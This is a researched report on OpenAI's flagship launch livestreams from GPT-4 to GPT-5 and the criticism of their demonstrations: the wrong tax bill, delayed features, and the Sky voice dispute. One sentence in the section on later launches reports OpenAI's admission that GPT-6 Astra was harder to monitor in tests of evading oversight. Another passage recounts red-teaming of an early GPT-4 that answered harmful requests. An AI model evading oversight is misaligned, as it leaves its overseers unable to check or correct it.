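# OpenAI's flagship launch livestreams, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the criticism of their demonstrations

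## The livestreams, their audience and how a demonstration can mislead

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announces many of its products in livestreams, in which its staff introduce and demonstrate them. The recordings stay on YouTube. Three of these livestreams introduced a flagship model, the general-purpose model that OpenAI presents as its best at the time: GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. All three are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and then respond to text or images from the user.

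The 2023 stream led to a dispute over a wrong tax bill and a sketch-to-website feature that users could not yet try, the 2024 stream to one over a voice that resembled a film star's, and the 2025 stream to one over charts whose bars did not match their numbers. Before turning to these disputes, this report describes what kind of event the streams were, who watched them, and how much a live demonstration can prove.

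### Three streams side by side

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 March 2023 | 13 May 2024 | 7 August 2025 |
| Length | about 25 minutes | 26 minutes | over an hour |
| Presenters | Greg Brockman | Mira Murati as host, with colleagues | Sam Altman, Brockman and 16 others |
| Intended audience | mainly developers | everyone, including free users | ChatGPT users and developers |
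| Viewers' discussion | Discord | unclear | OpenAI's forum; YouTube comments usually off |

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, presented the GPT-4 stream almost alone. In the video's description, as copied by the site Upcarta, OpenAI invited viewers to join him for a "developer demo showcasing GPT-4 and some of its capabilities/limitations" and to discuss it on the chat service Discord. Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI's GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things*, also took developers to be the main audience, though some of what Brockman showed would suit anyone. The software developer Simon Willison described the stream as 25 minutes of live demos and was most struck by the one in which GPT-4 worked through tax questions (Willison, 2023).

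OpenAI's *Spring Update* (2024) widened the pitch, presenting GPT-4o as the new flagship model and promising free users more capabilities. Murati, then chief technology officer, opened by stressing how important it was to have a product "broadly available to everyone", as Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces GPT-4o and More at Spring Update Event* reported. The stream was about as short as Brockman's, at 26 minutes according to a 2026 AI-generated article on gentic.news. This time there was an audience of two to three dozen people in the room. Cybart, in *OpenAI's Spring Update Event, GPT-4o, Apple Hardware at the OpenAI Event*, judged from the applause that they were OpenAI employees, who would not have been a neutral audience.

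The GPT-5 stream was a bigger production. Altman, the chief executive, said beforehand that it would be "longer than usual", at about an hour, according to 9to5Mac's *How to watch OpenAI's 'longer than usual' GPT-5 reveal*. The opening post of *Release of GPT-5* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, named 18 presenters. Forum members expected news for both ChatGPT users and developers, and one wrote in the thread during the broadcast that it had gone past the hour.

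That opening post also explained that people should write on the forum because on YouTube "usually the comments are turned off". Three weeks later the host of another thread, *Introducing GPT-Realtime in the API* (2025), made the same remark about a stream on voice models. Both posts describe OpenAI's usual practice, so neither confirms that comments were off on 7 August. If they were, a viewer who spotted a mistake could not point it out to others watching on the same page.

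### How many people watched

Only the GPT-4 stream has viewing figures with a date and a usable source. Shawn Wang, writing in the newsletter Latent Space, recorded 1.5 million views in the first 20 hours, enough for fifth place among YouTube's trending videos. By September 2023 the count had passed 3 million, according to Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?*

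The two counts show how quickly interest in such a video fades. The stream gained about 75,000 views an hour in its first 20 hours, but an average of only a few hundred an hour over the following months. View counts can therefore be compared fairly only if they were taken the same length of time after each broadcast. A stream measured on its second day may look half as popular as one measured after six months, even if as many people watched both on the day. Nobody seems to have published a reliable dated count for GPT-4o or GPT-5, and current YouTube totals would not help much because they combine launch-day views with later ones.

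The number of views also differs from the number of viewers. One person who leaves the live broadcast and returns for the replay may add two views, while a whole office watching one screen adds one. The British newspaper The Sun also relayed the GPT-5 feed on its own channel as *LIVE* (2025), a 78-minute video with 5,289 views according to one listing. OpenAI's count excludes those views, as well as views of any other relay or of clips on social media. The GPT-4 figures therefore show that a developer demo reached far more people than developers' tools usually do, but not whether the audience grew or shrank over the next two launches.

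### What being live adds

The standard example of the alternative is "Hands-on with Gemini", a video Google released in December 2023 to show off its new model, Gemini. The conversation it shows, in which a person talks about what a camera sees and the model immediately replies aloud, never took place. Google made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", a spokesperson said in a statement that Android Authority quoted. Google dubbed in the spoken exchange later, as Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* pointed out. Some of the prompts on screen also differed from those the model had received, according to Gizmodo's *Google Definitely Had Its 'Hands-On' That Gemini AI Demo*.

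Robison (2023) reported in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* that Hsiao, a Google vice president, insisted the video was "completely real" and that the company had only shortened parts of it. Google did disclose the reduced waiting times and shortened answers in a note under the video, and it had described the method in a blog post for developers. Her defence may well hold if "real" means that the answers came from Gemini. But people were impressed because the model seemed to follow a scene and chat about it as it unfolded, and they could not tell from the note that somebody had picked out the frames and typed the questions.

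A livestream makes this kind of editing much harder. Viewers see the prompt go in, wait for the answer as long as the presenter does, and see any mistakes the model makes. It is fair to give OpenAI some credit for taking that risk.

It covers only the live part of a launch, though. For GPT-5 OpenAI also made an edited video, which is a different kind of evidence from the livestream. It invited five outside developers to its headquarters, paid them for a couple of hours with the model and had a professional crew film them. Willison (2025), who was one of the five, disclosed the payment and a non-disclosure agreement, and noted that most of the footage of him in the final video was about drawings of pelicans.

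A larger problem is that viewers of a livestream can't see what happened before it began. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of tasks, and the presenters try ten unrelated tasks in rehearsal. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If they repeat a successful task on stage and it works again, the audience may well assume the model usually succeeds. Presenters could create this impression without bad faith, since it is sensible to rehearse. There is no evidence that OpenAI selected its examples this way, but viewers couldn't tell from the broadcast if it had.

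### Four questions to ask of a demonstration

**Was the output correct?** A fluent answer looks much the same whether it is right or wrong, and a livestream moves on before anyone can check. Willison, a software expert, was watching closely and was impressed by the tax demonstration, which ended in a wrong figure. Checking takes time and knowledge of the subject, so in practice it happens after the stream.

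**Was the example typical?** One success shows that a model can do a task, but not how often it succeeds. Measuring that takes many cases. A benchmark provides them as a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models can be compared. Benchmarks can also mislead, for example if their tasks are unlike the ones people actually have, but they do count failures. Failures may also appear in the system card, the document in which OpenAI reports a model's safety tests and known risks. OpenAI has an obvious reason not to dwell on failures in a launch livestream.

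**Could users get the feature?** OpenAI sometimes demonstrates a capability before the general public can use it. After the GPT-4 stream, staff of the code-sharing site CodePen wanted to try the sketch feature but found that it was "not quite open to us yet". Regular viewers had come to expect this, and one forum member's mock bingo card for the GPT-5 launch included the square "here's benchmarks for a model we'll never release". OpenAI uses the label "research preview" for early versions that it is still studying, whether or not the public can try them. ChatGPT itself began as one in November 2022, free and open to everyone. To judge a demonstration, one needs to know when ordinary users got the feature and whether they got the version they had seen.

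**Were the data drawn accurately?** On a bar chart whose axis starts at zero, the bar for a score of 60 should be twice as tall as the bar for a score of 30. This is the easiest of the four questions to answer, because anyone can check it with a screenshot and a ruler. It is also the narrowest, since an accurately drawn chart may still rest on an unfair comparison.

The dispute over the GPT-4o voice concerned likeness and consent, so it does not fit under any of these headings. It would have arisen even if everything in the demonstration had worked as shown.

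### The format after GPT-5

OpenAI has kept streaming since August 2025, but flagship models have had a smaller part in it. In OpenAI's list of past livestreams, as of 13 October 2026, the next numbered flagship after GPT-5 was GPT-5.6, which shared its stream of 9 July 2026 with a product called ChatGPT Work. In the eleven months between them, OpenAI held streams about voice models, an image generator and the Atlas browser, as well as a developer conference and a company announcement. The day before the GPT-5.6 stream, it held one for GPT-Live, the models that now run ChatGPT's voice mode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release*, 2026).

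The list is incomplete, so it is only weak evidence that OpenAI streamed no other model launch in those months. OpenAI livestreamed its announcement of the video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Video Model Generates Audio and Has Its Own App* (2025), but the list has no entry for it. The list also omits the keynote of DevDay 2026, the company's developer conference, which OpenAI had scheduled for live broadcast on 29 September, according to Boero's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026), published that afternoon.

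For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, the accounts of people who covered the launch are better evidence. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes a closed press briefing, which Brockman ended with the words of the title. Franzen's publication was sent launch materials in advance. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Asked whether Astra qualified, Brockman left it to others to decide but added "I think we're there", a remark that *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) took from the Washington Post. OpenAI announced the model on its forum in *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, which linked to a written post. OpenAI's *GPT-TV*, a web page "powered by GPT-6 Astra", has a channel labelled "Livestream".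 It is unclear what ran on that channel, but Astra probably had no launch livestream of the older kind.

It is not clear whether this was a loss for the public. The demonstration at the briefing was a video in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. As the Gemini affair showed, a video is weaker evidence than a live attempt. But reporters at the briefing could question the people responsible, which viewers of a stream with its comments switched off cannot do. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported OpenAI's admission that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, along with chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's remarks on what the company would have to do about it.

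OpenAI also still launches models on stage. At DevDay 2026 it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which comes close to Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price, according to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* by the Chinese technology writer 赛博禅心 (2026). Sol was one of 25 announcements that day. Altman's keynote also included the news that OpenAI had reached its goal of building an AI research intern, which Constantin (2026) chose for her headline, *'We now have an AI research intern'*. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October and appears in OpenAI's *Recent news* as a written post, listed as a six-minute read.

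## GPT-4, March 2023: the sketched website and the wrong tax bill

Brockman opened the stream by saying that OpenAI had concentrated on GPT-4 for two years. He said it had rebuilt its training software, trained the model and then spent time "trying to figure out its capabilities, its risks" (transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Greg Brockman on GPT-4 development*). He then gave GPT-4 a series of tasks.

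### The demonstrations in order

Brockman started with a writing puzzle. GPT-4 summarised a long OpenAI blog post in one sentence, then rewrote the sentence so that every word began with the same letter. Brockman tried G, A and Q, and Capelouto noted that each result was grammatical. OpenAI gave the magazine Fortune a similar demonstration with the letter G. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the previous model, GPT-3.5, would have included words that began with other letters, according to Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says...* The puzzle suits a livestream because anyone can check first letters at a glance, but few viewers will have checked whether the sentence was still a fair summary.

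Next, GPT-4 followed instructions in ordinary English to write the code for a Discord bot, a program that reads and answers messages on the chat service. According to Appuals' *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Demonstrates GPT-4's Capabilities in Developer Livestream*, the bot had bugs and was slow to process an image, although it did recognise the picture. Appuals is not a strong source, since the same article credits GPT-4 with making videos from text, which it could not do. If anything, the problems count in OpenAI's favour, because developers considering GPT-4 need to know that its code may not run the first time.

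Brockman then turned to pictures. GPT-4 described a screenshot of a Discord channel, and Capelouto judged the description perfect. It also explained why a drawing of a squirrel photographing a nut was funny. The sketched website and the tax question followed.

### From a notebook to a web page

Brockman had sketched a simple website in a notebook. He photographed the page with his phone and gave the photo to GPT-4, which returned code in HTML, the language that sets out a web page's contents, and JavaScript, which makes a page respond to the user. He copied the code into CodePen, which immediately ran it in the browser as a working web page. The demonstration took less than two minutes. It began around 17:30 in the recording, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4 is a safer and more useful ChatGPT that understands images* (2023), and the tax demonstration began at 19:11.

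At about this point, Brockman marvelled that a network trained only "to predict what comes next" in documents had picked up such flexible skills (CEOInterviews, *Greg Brockman on AI capabilities*). The Decoder thought the demonstration was probably the best of the stream, and one of the YouTube comments Video Gamer collected called it "mind blowing".

The demonstration was new in that GPT-4 had to read handwriting, work out what each part of the drawing stood for and write code that ran. But the page was small and needed no user accounts, stored data or server of its own, which are what make most real websites hard to build. Writing the code was also less novel than reading the drawing. CodePen's writer typed a one-line request for a page with a button that opens a random Wikipedia article, and GPT-4 produced one that worked "pretty darn nicely". For a site as simple as Brockman's, the photo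 mainly saved him from typing a description.

### Six months without image input

Paying ChatGPT subscribers got GPT-4 that day, but only for text. OpenAI described image input on its launch page as "a research preview and not publicly available" and said it was preparing the feature with a single partner, Be My Eyes, a Danish company whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers. Capelouto also reported that afternoon that the public couldn't use the feature yet.

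OpenAI disclosed the limit, so it would be unfair to treat the sketch demonstration as a trick. But someone who saw only a clip of the website appearing had no reason to look up the launch page, and the page gave no date for the wider release. OpenAI was more hopeful about the timing for its partner, Be My Eyes. Be My Eyes had been testing its assistant with a few employees since early February, and users would have it "in weeks", according to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*.

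The stated reason for the wait at launch was further safety testing, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unveils new GPT-4 language model that allows ChatGPT to 'see'*. The main worry turned out to be how GPT-4 handled faces. It could recognise well-known people, such as Altman, because its training data contained many pictures of them. It could also misjudge a stranger's gender or mood, or misidentify someone. OpenAI began blurring faces in the photos that Be My Eyes users sent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, which drew on reporting by the New York Times. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said the company wanted "a two-way conversation with the public" and would accept it if people wanted none of this.

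Blind users, however, had a good argument for face descriptions. Many wanted to know what the people around them looked like, as sighted people do in any public place. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the image feature, reports "many impassioned comments" from them. As a compromise, OpenAI worked on letting the app describe faces without naming anyone.

The system card also describes some of what OpenAI did in that time. The Be My Eyes trial grew from nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers to 16,000, who were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day by September. More than a thousand other people tried an early version over three months. One tester complained that the model "very confidently" reported a dish that was not on the menu, and Be My Eyes warned people not to rely on it for reading prescriptions or crossing the street. By release, OpenAI's own tests showed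 the model refusing more than 98% of requests to identify a person.

That benefit is enough to justify a delay, though safety may not have been the only cause. OpenAI predicted on its launch page that it would be "severely capacity constrained" in serving GPT-4, and images would have added to the load. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for the delay.

The general rollout began gradually on 24 September 2023, more than six months after the stream, according to *GPT-4 Opens Its Eyes*. One early user built a tool that turned a screenshot of a web page into code and then corrected its own mistakes, so the ability Brockman had shown reached the public. The same article cautioned that the circulating examples were hand-picked and that the model behaved inconsistently.

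### Alice and Bob's tax bill

For his last demonstration, Brockman told GPT-4 that it was "TaxGPT" and instructed it to spell out every step so that anyone could verify the result. He pasted in what he called "about 16 pages' worth of tax code", followed by seven sentences about a married couple, Alice and Bob, whose son Charlie was born in 2017. In 2018 they earned $36,991 and $41,990, filed jointly and took the standard deduction, a fixed amount that US taxpayers can subtract from their income.

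Brockman first asked for the deduction, and GPT-4 correctly answered $24,000. Then he asked for the total tax. GPT-4 worked through the calculation and got $10,597.68. Finally, it turned its explanation into a rhyming poem.

The tax bill was about 70% too high. Libin Zhang, a tax attorney, pointed out the error in the journal Tax Notes Federal on 5 June, almost twelve weeks after the stream. In August, Tax Notes (2023) published a fuller explanation by Blair-Stanek and colleagues, who had created the example Brockman used.

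In 2020 the researchers had published SARA, a set of 376 invented tax cases for testing how well AI models reason about statutes. Brockman's seven sentences matched one of these cases word for word, including a stray percent sign that marks a comment in the original file. His "tax code" also came from SARA. It consisted of nine sections of US tax law that the researchers had shortened by hand, and the recording shows gaps in the paragraph numbers where they had made cuts. One cut removed section 1(j), which contains the lower tax rates that Congress set for 2018 to 2025, and left only rates from the 1990s. The researchers had kept the larger standard deduction for 2018, so GPT-4 got that part right.

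The two bills can be worked out side by side:

| | Rates in the pasted text | Actual rates for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint income | $78,981 | $78,981 |
| Income after the $24,000 deduction | $54,981 | $54,981 |
| Tax on the first band | 15% of $36,900 = $5,535 | 10% of $19,050 = $1,905 |
| Tax on the rest | 28% of $18,081 = $5,062.68 | 12% of $35,931 = $4,311.72 |
| **Total** | **$10,597.68** | **$6,216.72** |

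Even the lower figure is the tax before credits. None of the nine sections covers the child tax credit, which would probably have reduced a real bill for parents of a one-year-old.

SARA's answer key gives $10,598 for this case because the key is based on the shortened law. Blair-Stanek and colleagues infer that OpenAI compared GPT-4's answer with the key, saw that they matched and assumed the answer was right. They had warned in their 2020 paper that SARA's answers differ from those under current law.

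To test the explanation, they repeated the demonstration with the same version of GPT-4 and the same instructions. It gave $10,597.68 on each of three runs. When they put section 1(j) back and changed nothing else, GPT-4 used the newer rates in place of the old ones and answered $6,216.72.

The mistake on stage was therefore mostly the fault of the people who chose the text and checked the result, since GPT-4 applied the law it had been given. It might ideally have warned that the rates looked out of date, but Brockman had told it to apply that text.

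Tax Notes' *Off the Beaten Tax* (2023) reported that, just before the calculation, Brockman said that GPT-4 was not a certified tax professional, "nor am I", and that people should always check with their tax adviser. He also said that he had been unable to solve the problem himself until he followed the model's reasoning, and that he then understood it. Step-by-step working lets a reader check the arithmetic, which was correct here, but it doesn't help a reader who doesn't know that part of the law is missing.

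Others had no better chance of catching the error. In a demonstration for Fortune, OpenAI researchers gave GPT-4 part of the tax code and a question about a couple's taxes. Kahn wrote that it "seemingly" produced the right amount in about a second, but added that he hadn't been able to double-check. A writer at the financial site ForexLive wrote that GPT-4 was "on the path to putting millions of accountants out of work". Three days after the stream, however, NPR (2023) reported a researcher's view that letting GPT do your taxes would be a very bad idea.

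Blair-Stanek and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on all the SARA cases, this time counting SARA's own answers as correct. It got 186 of 276 true-or-false questions right, or 67%, where guessing would give about 50%. In one question, it granted Alice a tax exemption for her husband under a rule that applies only to couples who don't file jointly, although the question said that she and her husband did.

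The other 100 cases asked for an amount of tax, as Brockman had. GPT-4 declined to answer two. It came within 10% of the right amount in 76 cases and within a dollar in 31, one of which was the case from the stream. In the 22 cases where it missed by 10% or more, the researchers found that every mistake came from misreading the statutes and none from arithmetic. So even under SARA's simplified rules, the audience saw GPT-4 do something it managed less than a third of the time. The researchers still called this a large advance on what they had thought possible a few years earlier.

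Models still struggle to complete whole tax returns unaided. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima et al., 2026) found that GPT-6 got 38% of test returns entirely right unaided and 66% with web search. It got 100% right when it first turned the tax forms into a program and corrected that program against worked examples. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee et al., 2025) reported that the best unaided score in July 2025, on an earlier year's version of the test, was 32%.

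### What OpenAI said about safety, and what it withheld

Write-ups of the stream mention safety only in passing, noting the tax warning and Brockman's opening remark that OpenAI had studied the model's risks, tested it with partners and tuned its behaviour. OpenAI gave much more detail on its launch page. It described six months of work on alignment, which means trying to make the model behave as its developers and users intend, and said that more than 50 outside experts had red-teamed the model, or tried to provoke harmful behaviour.

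Nathan Labenz, a red-teamer who tested GPT-4 before this work took effect, later called that version "totally amoral" in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. He said it would answer even a question about how to kill as many people as possible. OpenAI reported that the released model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content and scored 40% higher on an internal test of factual accuracy. Its average score was still only 70% to 80% on questions designed to trip it up, according to The Decoder. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the improvements are hard to judge without seeing the questions.

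OpenAI acknowledged on the launch page that GPT-4 still invented facts, could be "confidently wrong in its predictions" and would break its rules if a user found the right wording. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a system card that listed over-reliance among the risks, along with bias, disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity. The tax demonstration was a small case of over-reliance by OpenAI itself.

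Critics objected more to what OpenAI left out. The technical report gave no details of the model's size, training data, computing power or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complained that the 98-page report proudly disclosed "*nothing*" about the training set, as Kahn reported. In *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT—but OpenAI won't say why* (2023), Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face called OpenAI "a fully closed company" whose scientific communication resembled press releases.

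Sutskever told Kahn that the secrecy was mainly about competition, and that safety would become an important reason later, when models could easily do great harm. His account is more candid than the report, which gives both reasons without ranking them. A company may reasonably protect its methods from rivals, but doing so makes its results harder for others to check. OpenAI said that a minority of the exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data and that it had reported the lower score whenever removing them made a difference, but outsiders could not verify this.

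The tax case raises the same problem. SARA had been online since 2020, and GPT-4's training data included material from the public internet and mostly ended in September 2021. That data may have included Alice and Bob's case and its answer. Simple recall is an unlikely explanation, however, because when Blair-Stanek and colleagues reran the case with the missing rates restored, GPT-4 gave a different figure from the one in SARA's answer key.

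## GPT-4o, May 2024: the talking assistant, the Sky voice and the safety tests

OpenAI built its next flagship launch, the Spring Update of 13 May 2024, around conversation. Murati opened with a desktop app and a simpler interface, then brought on two research leads, Mark Chen and Barret Zoph, who spent most of the remaining time talking to ChatGPT.

### What ChatGPT did on stage

Chen told ChatGPT he was nervous and asked for feedback on his breathing. When he panted into the phone, it told him to slow down, saying "you're not a vacuum cleaner", according to the machine transcript in Coconote's *New GPT-40 Launch Announcement*. Chen said the model improved on the existing Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation, in three ways: users could interrupt it, it replied without the lag of two or three seconds, and it picked up on emotion. He then asked for a bedtime story about robots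 and love, and kept interrupting to ask for more drama, then a robotic voice, and finally a sung ending.

Zoph wrote 3x + 1 = 4 on a sheet of paper and asked for hints rather than the solution. ChatGPT led him to x = 1. On a laptop, it described a short program that plotted a year of weather data, then read the hottest months off the finished graph. Viewers on X had sent in requests. For one, ChatGPT interpreted between Murati, who spoke Italian, and Chen, who spoke English. For the last, Zoph showed it his face and asked what he was feeling, and it answered that he looked happy. When he said he had been showing people how useful and amazing it was, ChatGPT replied "oh stop it, you're making me blush".

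ChatGPT made two mistakes in the demonstrations. It said "I see it" before Zoph had shown it the equation, and it first described his selfie as a wooden surface. Zoph explained that the wooden surface was a picture he had sent earlier. If so, ChatGPT described a real picture accurately, which is less worrying than claiming to see an equation it had not been shown. VentureBeat found the demonstrations "riddled with some awkward moments", including the presenters' interruptions, though Chen was partly showing that users could interrupt.

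Chen also pointed out a cable running to his phone, which he said was there for "consistent internet". This was a sensible precaution, but it gave the presenters a steadier connection than many people would have on a phone in the street, and speed was one of the main things they were demonstrating.

### One model in place of three

The old Voice Mode used three models in sequence. One turned the user's speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 generated a reply, and a third turned the reply into speech. The average delay was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024).

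The chain also lost information. GPT-4 received only a transcript, and a transcript of Chen's panting would have been almost empty. GPT-4 couldn't detect a speaker's tone or tell several speakers apart, and because it produced only text, it couldn't laugh or sing.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single network that takes in and produces audio directly. OpenAI says the model responds to speech in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at best, similar to human response times in conversation. The average is about a seventeenth of the delay with GPT-4. The breathing exercise and the sung ending were well-chosen demonstrations because the old system could not have done either, even with a better language model.

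### From "the coming weeks" to December

Murati said on stage that OpenAI would roll out what viewers had seen "to everyone" over the next few weeks. OpenAI promised less in its written announcement, where it said that text and image features would start to reach users that day and that paying Plus subscribers would get the new voice "in alpha" (an early test) "in the coming weeks".

| Date in 2024 | What happened | Time since the stream |
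|---|---|---|
| 13 May | GPT-4o's text and image features start to reach users | none |
| 25 June | OpenAI postpones the voice test by a month | 6 weeks |
| 30 July | A small group of Plus subscribers gets the voice | 11 weeks |
| 24 September | Release to all Plus and Team subscribers begins, first in the US | 19 weeks |
| 12 December | Camera and screen sharing start to reach paying users | 30 weeks |

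OpenAI had planned to start the test in late June. VentureBeat's *OpenAI delays release of new ChatGPT Voice Mode* quoted the company's two reasons for the delay: the model had to get better at detecting and refusing certain content, and OpenAI had to prepare for millions of users while keeping responses real-time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT fans are furious as OpenAI delays rollout of next-gen Voice Mode* (2024) reported that users were angry.

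Many people had expected the new voice immediately, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* blamed confusing communication. Willison (2024) warned two days after the stream that the "big new features" were not in the version subscribers had received. ChatGPT already had an older Voice Mode, so users who selected GPT-4o and started talking could easily have mistaken the old system for the new one.

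The September release left out the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*. The camera feature used in the equation and selfie demonstrations took nearly seven months to arrive, as Neowin's *ChatGPT mobile apps now support video and screensharing in Advanced Voice mode* noted. GPT-4's image input had taken about as long, but OpenAI had given the public no date for it. This time it named a date before the work was ready, which is harder to defend than the delay itself.

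The released version, which OpenAI called Advanced Voice Mode, did much of what the stage version had done. Users could interrupt it, and OpenAI said it sensed and responded to emotion, according to Quartz. Willison used the camera to introduce ChatGPT to his chickens by name, and it could identify each of them later in the conversation.

As a precaution over copyright, OpenAI instructed the first release, a test version, not to sing and built filters to block music, according to the company's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). The first users therefore could not have heard the end of Chen's bedtime story sung, as the audience did.

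Conversation was also less fluid than it had looked. Advanced Voice Mode waited for silence before it answered, so a short pause or a background noise could make it speak at the wrong moment. OpenAI described these faults in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), its announcement of the replacement, so it had a reason to emphasize them. Still, Murati had named background noise and interruptions as the hard parts of conversation that GPT-4o now handled. ChatGPT's voice ran on a model from the GPT-4o era until July 2026, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑Live*. The replacement launched without camera or screen sharing, so anyone who wanted those had to switch back to the older voice.

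### Sky and Scarlett Johansson

The voice on stage was Sky, one of ChatGPT's five original voices. Many viewers thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson in *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. Altman had called it his favourite film, and he posted just the word "her" on X after the announcement.

OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives a timeline for the Sky voice. The casting call went out on 10 May 2023 and drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. The casting team picked 14 actors and then narrowed the list further. OpenAI chose five, who recorded in San Francisco in June and July. On 11 September, Altman spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice, and she declined a week later through her agent. Sky and the other four voices were released to users on 25 September.

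On 10 May 2024, three days before the stream, Altman contacted Johansson's team again and asked whether she would reconsider. Johansson said that he made contact two days before the stream, and that OpenAI unveiled the product before they could speak. OpenAI began talking to her team on 15 May and withdrew the Sky voice on 19 May.

Johansson made her objection public the next day. She said Altman had told her that her voice would be "comforting to people" who were uneasy about AI, and that Sky sounded so much like her that "my closest friends and news outlets could not tell the difference" (NPR, *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice*, 2024). Her lawyers had sent OpenAI two letters asking how it had made the voice. Altman replied that the voice was not hers and "was never intended to resemble hers", and apologised for not communicating better. OpenAI had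 published its account of the casting on 19 May but did not mention Altman's first approach to Johansson until 22 May, after she had disclosed it. The omission probably made the rest of the account harder to believe.

### Copying, resemblance and the "her" post

OpenAI almost certainly did not clone Johansson's voice. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* draws on casting documents, interviews with people involved, and short recordings of the Sky actor's first voice test, in which her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* reports that Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, compared Sky with Johansson's real voice and found no match. Gupta cautioned that no detection system is perfect and that only OpenAI knows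 what it trained on. The recordings are better evidence than his test because they show where the voice came from.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI chose the actor because she resembled Johansson. The casting flyer asked for non-union actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" voices. The actor's agent said OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or the film to her. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said Murati alone made the final decisions and Altman was travelling for much of the process. Murati told NPR she'd had to listen to Johansson's voice after people made the comparison.

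All of this counts against deliberate imitation, but much of it comes from OpenAI or from people who worked with it. The actor could truthfully report what she was told without knowing what those who chose her had in mind. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* also pointed out that it remained unknown whether Altman had ever privately suggested Johansson as an inspiration.

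For that article, researchers at Arizona State University used several AI models to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the other actresses' voices were, and the researchers estimated that her vocal tract and the one implied by Sky's voice were the same length. Sky's voice was slightly higher and more expressive, while Johansson's was slightly breathier. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

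The 98% figure supports Johansson's complaint that people could confuse her voice with Sky's, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI intended the resemblance. If she was closer than 98% of 600 actresses, about a dozen were closer still. The models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell above her, and nobody supposes that OpenAI was imitating Russell. A search for warm, charismatic voices among hundreds of actors is quite likely to find someone who sounds like a film star.

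Altman, however, plainly invited the comparison by posting the film's title after the launch of the talking assistant, days after he had asked the film's star to lend her voice. That would be a poor way to treat someone who had already said no, even if the resemblance was an accident.

It could also matter legally, because a company can be liable for using a soundalike even if it doesn't copy a recording. In the 1980s Ford asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in its advertisements, hired an impersonator when she refused, and lost in the US appeal courts. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, told the Post that Johansson might have a strong case on similar grounds. But unlike Ford, OpenAI cast Sky's actor months before its first known approach to Johansson. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, thought a jury would probably have to decide whether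 people could identify the voice as Johansson's, and that OpenAI would have to explain both the post and the late second approach.

The actor herself, whom OpenAI has not named, said that the backlash felt personal because Sky was "just my natural voice".

### What OpenAI said about safety

Murati said a few sentences about safety before the demonstrations. She said it was hard to release such technology "in a way that's both useful and also safe", and that GPT-4o brought new challenges because it worked with audio and vision in real time. She said OpenAI was building protections against misuse and talking to governments, the media, the entertainment industry, red-teamers and civil society. She did not name a specific risk or give a test result.

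*Hello GPT-4o* reports that more than 70 outside experts had tested the model and that OpenAI had assessed it under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules for catastrophic risks. The scorecard, dated five days before the stream, rates GPT-4o as low risk for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for acting autonomously. It rates persuasion as medium, the highest level at which OpenAI's rules allowed release.

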